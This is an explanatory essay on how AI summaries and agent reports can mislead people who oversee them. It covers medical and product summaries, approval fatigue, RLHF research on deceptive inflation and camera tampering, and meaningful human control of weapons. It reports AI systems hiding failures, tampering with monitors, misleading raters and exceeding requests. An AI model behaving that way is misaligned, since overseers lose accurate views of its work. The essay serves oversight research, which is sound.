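AI summaries of scientific papers often leave out qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. The summaries came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They ran the newest of these models in March 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

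The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the numbers that limited it, moved from the past tense to the present, or recommended an action. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 60% of patients" might become "the drug reduces pain". Generalised conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and in 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, that prompt made generalised conclusions more likely. The share of summaries with generalised conclusions was higher than the share of original abstracts by 69 to 73 percentage points for LLaMA 3.3 70B and by 26 to 67 for DeepSeek, while the Claude models ranged from one point below the originals to 20 above.

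Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 clinical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

The measure is strict. It counts even a change of tense, which would seldom mislead a doctor, whereas dropping "in patients under 60" could do much more harm. The study didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified.

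### Changes of tone and readers' choices

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether summaries changed the tone of the original text. GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. For the product reviews, the rate was between 14.5% and 16% for three of the models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini.

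A summary can get a different sentiment label from the original text without distorting it. In one example, a reviewer praised a tablet's apps and light weight, complained about its storage and returned it. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral but classified GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it as negative. A shopper might reasonably think the summary was fair.

The researchers later tested whether such changes affect readers. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that, among 70 participants, those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the first group as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely in relative terms.

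This effect probably doesn't apply to ordinary summaries. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers looked for extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive. In the 2025 results, 1.4% to 2.2% of product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment is good evidence that a reframed summary can change a choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

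The direction of the change may also depend on the material. Quan found in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of hotel reviews made hotels sound better, especially those with low ratings or few reviews. Those are probably the hotels whose complaints customers most need to see.

### What summaries of patients' records leave out

In hospitals, omissions seem to be a more common problem than invented details (hallucinations). *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. In one hallucination, the summary described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe", which could lead a doctor to choose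 the wrong treatment. The 46 omissions may be an undercount, since physicians can report a missing fact only if they know it from somewhere else.

Lin and colleagues also cite *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. 47% of the summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations, but the study found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

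Lin and colleagues built a tool that automatically finds omissions in AI summaries of patients' notes. Using doctors' own summaries and records from 5,000 hospital stays, they trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would cover. For a new patient, the tool takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences, has a language model check whether the AI summary covers each one, and shows the reader any that are missing.

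Two doctors reviewed the tool's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The figure would be lower if both doctors had to agree, and it might be higher if they reviewed more than ten candidates.

Doctors' summaries leave things out too, but AI summaries scored lower for completeness (4.5 out of 5, compared with 5) in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. The AI summaries scored about the same for correctness and higher for conciseness, so the total scores were equal. Both clinicians reviewing a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor had written it and 85.3% when AI had. The equal totals are less reassuring than they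 seem, because conciseness doesn't make up for leaving out important information such as an allergy.

### Supervising an agent through its own reports

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out many steps on a user's behalf. A coding agent might read files, search the web, run commands and rewrite part of a program. If it takes 600 steps in an hour and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to read each one, reading them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. Supervisors therefore rely on summaries, which the agent often writes itself.

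| What the supervisor reads | What it describes | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent is going to do | A log of the commands it ran |
| Progress report | What it has done so far | The log and the current state of the files |
| Summary of its reasoning | Why it took those steps | Nothing conclusive, since a log records actions and not reasons |
| Test results | Whether the program works | Separate tests, if the agent wrote its own |

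An AI that summarizes medical records for a doctor is describing treatment that other people gave, but when an agent reports on its own work, a single misunderstanding can affect both the work and the report. For example, an agent that takes "delete the old backups" to mean "delete the backups" will probably delete every backup and report that it has completed the task.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, several relied on the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done instead of reading all the code. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or trusted the agent when they were unfamiliar with the programming tools. One skimmed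 the agent's closing summary and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said".

Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects. Many drafted the plan with the agent and gave it only small tasks, which made it more reasonable to rely on the plan. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show that some experienced users have these habits, but not how common the habits are or how many errors get through as a result.

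### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on these interviews and reach a harsher conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that someone has to judge what an agent does while it is working, because developers can't test every sequence of actions before release. That person is usually the user, who also wants to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than the user can read them, and its account of its reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions.

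According to Mitchell and colleagues, overloaded users make quick judgements and approve an agent's requests out of habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills fresh, so they become less able to notice its mistakes. Their approvals may be used in training, which would reward the agent for writing reports that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that current ways of building and deploying agents actively weaken oversight, and they ask developers to give supervisors' mental needs the same priority as the agents' capabilities.

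This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its case that supervisors are overloaded is strong, but its evidence for a lasting decline in their abilities is weaker. Much of that evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI. It also includes the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the endoscopists may have searched less carefully without losing any skill. However, a supervisor who stops checking an agent's work will miss its mistakes even if they still know how to check.

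One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them. Others expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current rules require oversight anyway.

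### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Approval prompts often give people little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. That study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent acted with automatic approval in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both.

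A plain-English description of a command is easier to read than the command itself, but the model writes that description. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model can therefore give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. It recommends that the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, display its own warning above the model's description.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives detailed figures, but it promotes a feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

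In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. But as with any other filter, a user who no longer sees most prompts won't see the dangerous commands the check lets through.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less because the project wasn't their own.

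*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Some participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. A supervisor who approves one command at a time could easily miss this, because each command may be acceptable on its own.

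### What a summary must link to

The argument for summaries is that supervisors would otherwise see almost nothing. Nobody can read the full log of a busy agent, and many people can't interpret the raw commands in it. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may concern preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans and sometimes disagree with them.

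Some supervisors have even less time to read. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who handles combat systems while also monitoring a network of nearly a thousand nodes. They propose showing a busy technician only the riskiest step in an AI system's reasoning and keeping the rest for later audit. They haven't tested this, but a technician with that workload clearly wouldn't have time to read every line of reasoning.

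These arguments hold only if the supervisor can trace the summary back to the record. Each statement needs a link to the original wording of the entries behind it, so that a supervisor who reads that the pickup "was seen at a militia checkpoint" can find the "may be" in the original entry. When the summary covers an agent's work, those entries must come from the harness or another system that the agent can't alter, and must show effects such as which files changed. If a link leads only to more text by the agent, the supervisor is checking one part of the agent's account against another. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend audits that compare summaries of an agent's work with the raw log of its actions.

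Links from a summary's statements to log entries can't reveal what the summary omits. Every link in summary A would lead to a genuine log entry, but none would lead to an entry about the minibus. The summary therefore also has to link to the important entries that it doesn't cover. Lin and colleagues' tool finds such entries in hospital notes in less than 20 seconds, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. But it learned what matters from what doctors had included in past summaries, so it may overlook a fact that is important because it is unusual. A similar tool for agents' logs also couldn't be trained on decades of expert summaries, because agents are too new.

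Even good links help only supervisors who have time to follow them and think about what they find. In the life-support study, 11 students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a diagnosis that those readings contradicted. A supervisor with ten minutes can read about 30 of the 600 steps in the earlier example. If they use the agent's report to choose which 30, they will probably not see the steps that the report leaves out.

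## Feedback that rewards a system for looking good to its observer

The mistakes in earlier sections were mostly accidents of design or data, but training can produce such mistakes systematically. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings, and the raters often rely on logs, screenshots and reports that the system can influence. If a system can earn a higher rating by making this evidence look better instead of doing better work, training will push it to do so, even if nobody intended that.

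### Two policies and one rater

Suppose a developer is comparing two policies (rules for choosing actions) for an agent that installs software. Policy A succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures show in the log. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time, but its failures never show in the log.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 60% | 50% |
| Runs with a clean log | 60% | 100% |
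| Score from a rater who takes a clean log for success | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score from a rater who knows how each policy's logs arise | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Training on the first rater's scores favours B, the worse policy. The second rater prefers A.

General suspicion wouldn't help the first rater. If they gave every clean log half credit, the scores would be 0.3 and 0.5, and B would still score higher. The second rater does better because they know something about B in particular. They could have learned it by inspecting a few installations directly, since the chance that five random runs of B all succeeded is about 3%. A few inspections are enough because B fails so often. A policy that hid one failure in 1,000 runs would be as hard to catch as a filter that rarely misses. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the rater's knowledge goes out of date.

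### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people can't check what happened. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault whose equipment is too complicated for its owners to understand. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve. People approve a video of the diamond on its pedestal whether the diamond is really there or someone has tampered with the camera.

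The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One is a "direct translator", which answers from the information in the predictor, and the other is a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

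| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has visibly taken it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| It is gone, but the camera still shows it | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes the two, and a person labelling that video would give the wrong answer. Training on such cases favours the simulator.

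The argument depends on three assumptions: the predictor has information people lack, people can't follow the actions, and the system chooses actions by how the results will look. If the predictor had no information about the tampering, questioning it couldn't reveal the tampering. If people could follow the actions, they could reject a bad plan without relying on the video. If the system didn't search for videos people would approve, a misleading video could still occur, but the system's choice of actions wouldn't favor it.

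Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a real reporter would become a human simulator, and they think an honest reporter is also plausible. They favour many independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on them. A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explores ways to distinguish predicting that the diamond will stay in place from predicting only that the camera will show it there.

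### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a system's runs, software learns from their choices what they value, and training adjusts the system to produce more of it. In the usual model, a person prefers the first run to the second with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the true values of the runs, β is how reliably the person picks the better one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If β is 1 and one run is worth two points more, the person picks it 88% of the time. With enough choices, the software can work out the differences in value between all the runs, and so find the best policy.

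This works if people see everything that happened. A person who sees only a log judges a run by the value they expect from the log, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. Training then maximises the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Both errors are zero when the rater is right. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, which they measure here against the best policy:

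- *Deceptive inflation* raises the average overestimation error and the apparent value.
- *Overjustification* lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers the true value.

Policy B shows deceptive inflation. The first rater overestimates half of its runs by one point, so its average overestimation error is 0.5, compared with zero for A, and its apparent value is 1.0 instead of 0.6. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with an installer that is silent when it succeeds. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent can score better by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read, which leaves the rater better informed but worse off overall.

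By the theorem, if the top-rated policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not top-rated, then the top-rated policy must show at least one of these behaviours. The proof starts from the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the top-rated policy than for the best policy, because the top-rated policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both.

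| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The same run always produces the same log | The proof that training maximises apparent value no longer applies |
| The rater doesn't know which policy produced the log | A perfectly rational rater who knows the policy scores it correctly on average, like the second rater above |
| The top-rated policy and the truly best one differ | The theorem doesn't guarantee either behaviour |
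| The software treats the rater as having seen everything | Software that allows for the rater's limited view can do better, but not always |

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't make such calculations, but they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

Even with an exact model of what the rater saw and believed, software may lack the information it needs to infer what the rater values. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. The rater's choices then depend only on the average value of the two cases. Values of 5 and 5 would lead to the same choices as values of 0 and 10, so the software might infer that people want error messages switched off.

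Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters on two very small installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases they report. A version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In one task, a successful installation left a message and a hidden failure left a blank, so the agent gained nothing by hiding failures if the rater distrusted blanks enough. In one case, however, this distrust led the agent to attempt an installation it should have skipped. In the other task, a successful installation left a blank by default, and a rater who distrusted blanks led the agent to produce a long, unwanted log.

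They also suggest letting raters question the system about what happened. This again raises the problem of the reporter, which they still described as unsolved in 2024.

### When a well-meaning assistant limits the view

A system might hide information even if it has exactly the same goals as its user. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an ideal assistant that wants what the user wants but may not know all of the user's preferences. They call an action "observation-interfering" if it gives the user less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

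Such an assistant would often reveal more. In one example, an installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards gains one point if the installation worked and loses two if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the person doesn't run it and scores zero. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation worked, and gains 0.5 points on average. The ideal assistant therefore turns logging on.

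Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why it might do the opposite.

| Reason for hiding | Example | What removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows something the person doesn't | It removes incompatible versions from a list of software | An unlimited, cost-free way to tell the person |
| The assistant wants to learn the person's preferences | It misdescribes two computers to see which kind the person picks | A person who chooses in a way that reveals the preference, or free communication in both directions |
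| The person makes mistakes | It shows a short summary instead of the full manual | A person who always makes the best choice, if the assistant has no private information |

The first example resembles ordinary filtering. A person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, but a person who doesn't know the rule learns less. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the whole situation works can still form well-calibrated beliefs when the assistant hides things. If the policy changes, the person also needs to know how it changes. Few users of a large AI model could meet either condition.

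In the summary example, one of two commands is better, by either one point or seven. Both the manual and the summary show which is better, but only the manual shows by how much. The example uses Lang and colleagues' model of human error, in which people choose less reliably when the options seem close in value. With β at 1, a person who reads the summary compares an expected four points with zero and chooses correctly 98% of the time. A person who reads the manual chooses correctly about 87% of the time, because they are careless when only one point is at stake. Those mistakes lose only one point each, so the summary raises the average score only slightly, from 3.86 points to 3.93. This advantage could disappear if people erred in some other way.

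Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide up to four of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, every additional product it hid made the result worse. When it had two pieces of private information, it did best by hiding some products but not too many. If the person chose almost at random, however, it did best by hiding four, which left only one product to choose. An assistant that officially only informs can therefore make the decision by controlling what the person sees, though here it would do so for the person's benefit.

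### Evidence from trained models

These results describe what training rewards, but experiments are needed to show how far real models respond. The best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Forty-five people then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Correctness barely improved after training, but people approved more of the outputs, including many more wrong ones.

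| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the set-up. In the question task, the reward model, the software that scored answers during training, was never given the passage. The training code also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding right. According to Chandna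 and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, supplying the missing text, using a newer language model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and training no longer raised reward while lowering accuracy. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but that pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but probably not all of the misleading behaviour in the original experiment.

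Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two conditions, so they haven't shown that the original finding is false. But the figures in the table are no longer good evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. They come closer to showing what can happen when the judge can't see the source data. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

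Newer experiments still often use judges with a limited view. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer, using an AI judge that sees the instruction and the final screenshot but none of the agent's actions, and corrects for the judge's errors. A correction that assumed the same error rates for every policy wouldn't help with policies A and B, because it would rescale both scores and leave B ahead.

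*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a simple version of the camera problem. An agent moves a ball to a box on a four-by-four grid, and can score extra by blocking the camera that monitors it. The rate of tampering was 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and zero under a method introduced in *MONA* (2025). This method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent gets no credit for rewards it receives later, so it has no reason to block the camera to get them.

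The zero is encouraging, but the experiment gave the agent an overseer with perfect judgement. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows how much a real judge's assessment of a step can depend on seeing what follows. In one household task, an AI judge that saw only the earlier steps gave a score of 0.79 to putting an object down too early and 0.20 to opening a microwave that the agent needed. After seeing the whole task, it gave the microwave step 0.76. An overseer relying on the first scores would have rewarded the wrong step, even without any tampering.

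### Detecting a misleading record

One approach to detection is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and their probe separated those programs from sound ones almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models and found it no better than chance. Given the problems with their training, this result is weak evidence of how often probes fail, but success in detecting deliberately trained deception doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

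A probe for deception could also miss a misleading log that involves no deception. Policy B's log might be clean because a programmer forgot to turn on error messages, and training would still favour the policy. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two families of language models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour looked deceptive but did not come from a deceptive mechanism. In other tests, though, what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

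Raters can compare the record with what happened without having to judge the system's intent. The second rater needs to know only that half of B's clean logs come from failed installations. A developer can find this out by trying to run the software. An officer whose ratings help train targeting software has a harder job, because the officer may give a high rating to a tidy display with no doubtful objects before anyone has established what was in the building.

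## What meaningful human control requires of the operator's view

Theorists of meaningful human control have defined control in several ways since 2013, and the definition determines whether an officer with full authority but an incomplete view is in control.

### How the phrase acquired its conditions

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. He wanted the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons, and asked for a "robust definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, complains that Article 36 gave only a passing idea of what this would require. In 2016, Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, still treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments had to define the concept together. They also asked whether people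 should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which someone uses it. The difference matters here because an officer could have excellent control of a missile and no idea what is inside the building it will hit.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave one of the first detailed accounts in 2015, in a primer for a Washington think tank. They set three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
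- They have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control its use effectively.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. They extended John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own, to people working with machines. The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, if the people in charge have reason to spare ambulances, the system holds fire when an ambulance is there. The second, *tracing*, requires at least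 one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

In 2019, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, writing for people who have to build and use AI systems, described human control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" for the best operational outcome. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists the six dimensions that go with this description, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

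Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) wrote about oversight of AI in general. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, and epistemic access, meaning suitable knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation. The overseer also needs self-control, which exhaustion could remove, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who only wants to clear the queue would fail the last condition.

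### An officer with a working veto

Suppose the software has 200 recent frames of a building targeted for a strike and shows an officer 199 of them. The missing frame shows a school bus at the door, and the officer would have called off the strike if they had seen it. The officer has an hour to decide, has trained on the system and can stop the strike with one command.

| Account | Is the officer in control? | Ground | What the account needs |
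|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | No, on the stricter reading | The decision was conscious but not informed | A measure of information that doesn't depend on what the officer already knows |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not if "the system" includes the image software | The strike didn't respond to the reason for sparing the bus | A boundary drawn around the software as well as the weapon |
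| Boardman and Butcher | No | The choice was timely but not informed | A standard for how much information is enough |
| Sterz and colleagues | No | The officer had no epistemic access to the bus | The same standard |

Under Horowitz and Scharre's second condition, whether an officer has enough information depends partly on what the officer knows about the target. An officer who doesn't know about the bus can therefore meet the condition with only the information needed to strike an empty building. The condition protects the children only if someone compares the officer's picture of the building with what was actually there, as experimenters do when they score answers against the actual situation instead of the display. Their third condition also needs to cover the image software, because a military could test the missile thoroughly and never measure which frames the filter drops.

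Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the missile, it tracked the officer's reasons perfectly, because the officer wanted to hit the building and the missile hit it. Control fails only if the system also includes the software that chose the frames. Including that software is a fairly small extension of the theory, which already covers designers as well as users. But tracking describes how a system tends to respond, so one lost frame isn't enough to show that tracking failed. A filter that regularly drops frames with buses because its training data contained few buses is stronger evidence of failure than one that drops one decisive frame in a million.

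The tracing condition may still be met, because the officer understands the software in general terms and accepts responsibility for the strike. A commander may also have read the test results and approved the threshold. An identifiable person can therefore be held responsible for a strike that nobody would have wanted.

Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines a thermostat that learns to keep his office at the temperature he likes. One day, when he is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room during a meeting with a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous. The thermostat has failed to respond to a strong moral reason, but Wood holds that it is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting his colleague.

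That seems right about the thermostat, but Wood could have remembered the meeting. Suppose the same software also ran his calendar and had left the meeting out. He would still control the temperature, in the sense that the thermostat obeyed his settings, but not whether his colleague came to harm, because he had no reason to change the settings. The officer is in a similar position. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people should control, which is Roff and Moyes's question. Wood's argument supports the claim that someone controls a device, while the missing frame casts doubt on the claim that they control its effects.

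The six dimensions give more detail than a single verdict. The officer does well on freedom of choice, time and the ability to affect what happens, but poorly on understanding of the situation, which Boardman and McNeish define as understanding accurate enough for an informed choice. The remaining two fall in between. Training may have taught the officer that the filter drops some useful frames, and even roughly how many, but not that it dropped one this time. The six scores shouldn't be averaged, because the average would look respectable even though extra time can't make up for a frame the officer never sees.

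Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) consider meaningful human control relevant to the principle of distinction, which in the ethics of war requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. The officer can't apply that principle to children who appear only in the missing frame.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Operators can lack epistemic access in several ways, each with its own remedy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Its framework came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and responds in part to the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and gather evidence until it justifies stepping in. Monitoring has three preconditions.

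*Information availability* means that the cues reach the overseer in time and in a form the overseer can observe. *Information detection* means that the overseer notices them, and *information interpretation* means that the overseer correctly judges what they imply. The officer with 199 frames fails at availability. An officer who overlooked a bus outside the yellow box would fail at detection. The 11 students who checked every life-support reading and still missed the conflict may have failed at detection or interpretation. Training and clearer screens can help with both, but they can't supply missing cues.

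Signal detection theory also explains why the officer can't make up for the missing frame by being more cautious. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an observer tells dangerous cases from safe ones, from the observer's willingness to raise the alarm. Sensitivity is usually measured as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. If dangerous and safe cases look identical on the screen, the two rates are equal however cautious the officer is, and *d′* is zero.

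Take 1,000 proposed strikes, of which ten would be called off by anyone who saw a frame that the filter has dropped.

| | Bad strikes refused (of 10) | Sound strikes refused (of 990) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames hidden, officer refuses 5% of strikes | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Frames hidden, officer refuses 50% of strikes | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Frames shown, officer refuses 90% of bad strikes and 5% of sound ones | 9 | 49.5 | 2.9 |

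Without the frames, the officer could prevent half of the bad strikes only by refusing half of all proposed strikes, and no military would keep the officer or the software in place for long. In real cases, the officer usually has some clues, such as that the newest frame is six hours old or that every frame comes from one side of the building, and might refuse for that reason. Such clues raise *d′* above zero, but only if the display shows them.

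Gaube and colleagues count a correct understanding of the situation as part of an overseer's capability to intervene, along with authority, skill and willingness. The veto itself looks weaker on this account, because an officer who can press the button but has no reason to press it lacks part of that capability. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

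They also divide oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer deal with single outputs as they arrive. Those in the systemic layer look at many cases together and can retrain or redesign the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. Omissions are mostly a job for the systemic layer. The officer can't find the missing frame, but an analyst who samples the filter's rejects, or runs it on scenes with known contents, might discover that it drops buses, too late for the first building but possibly in time for the next.

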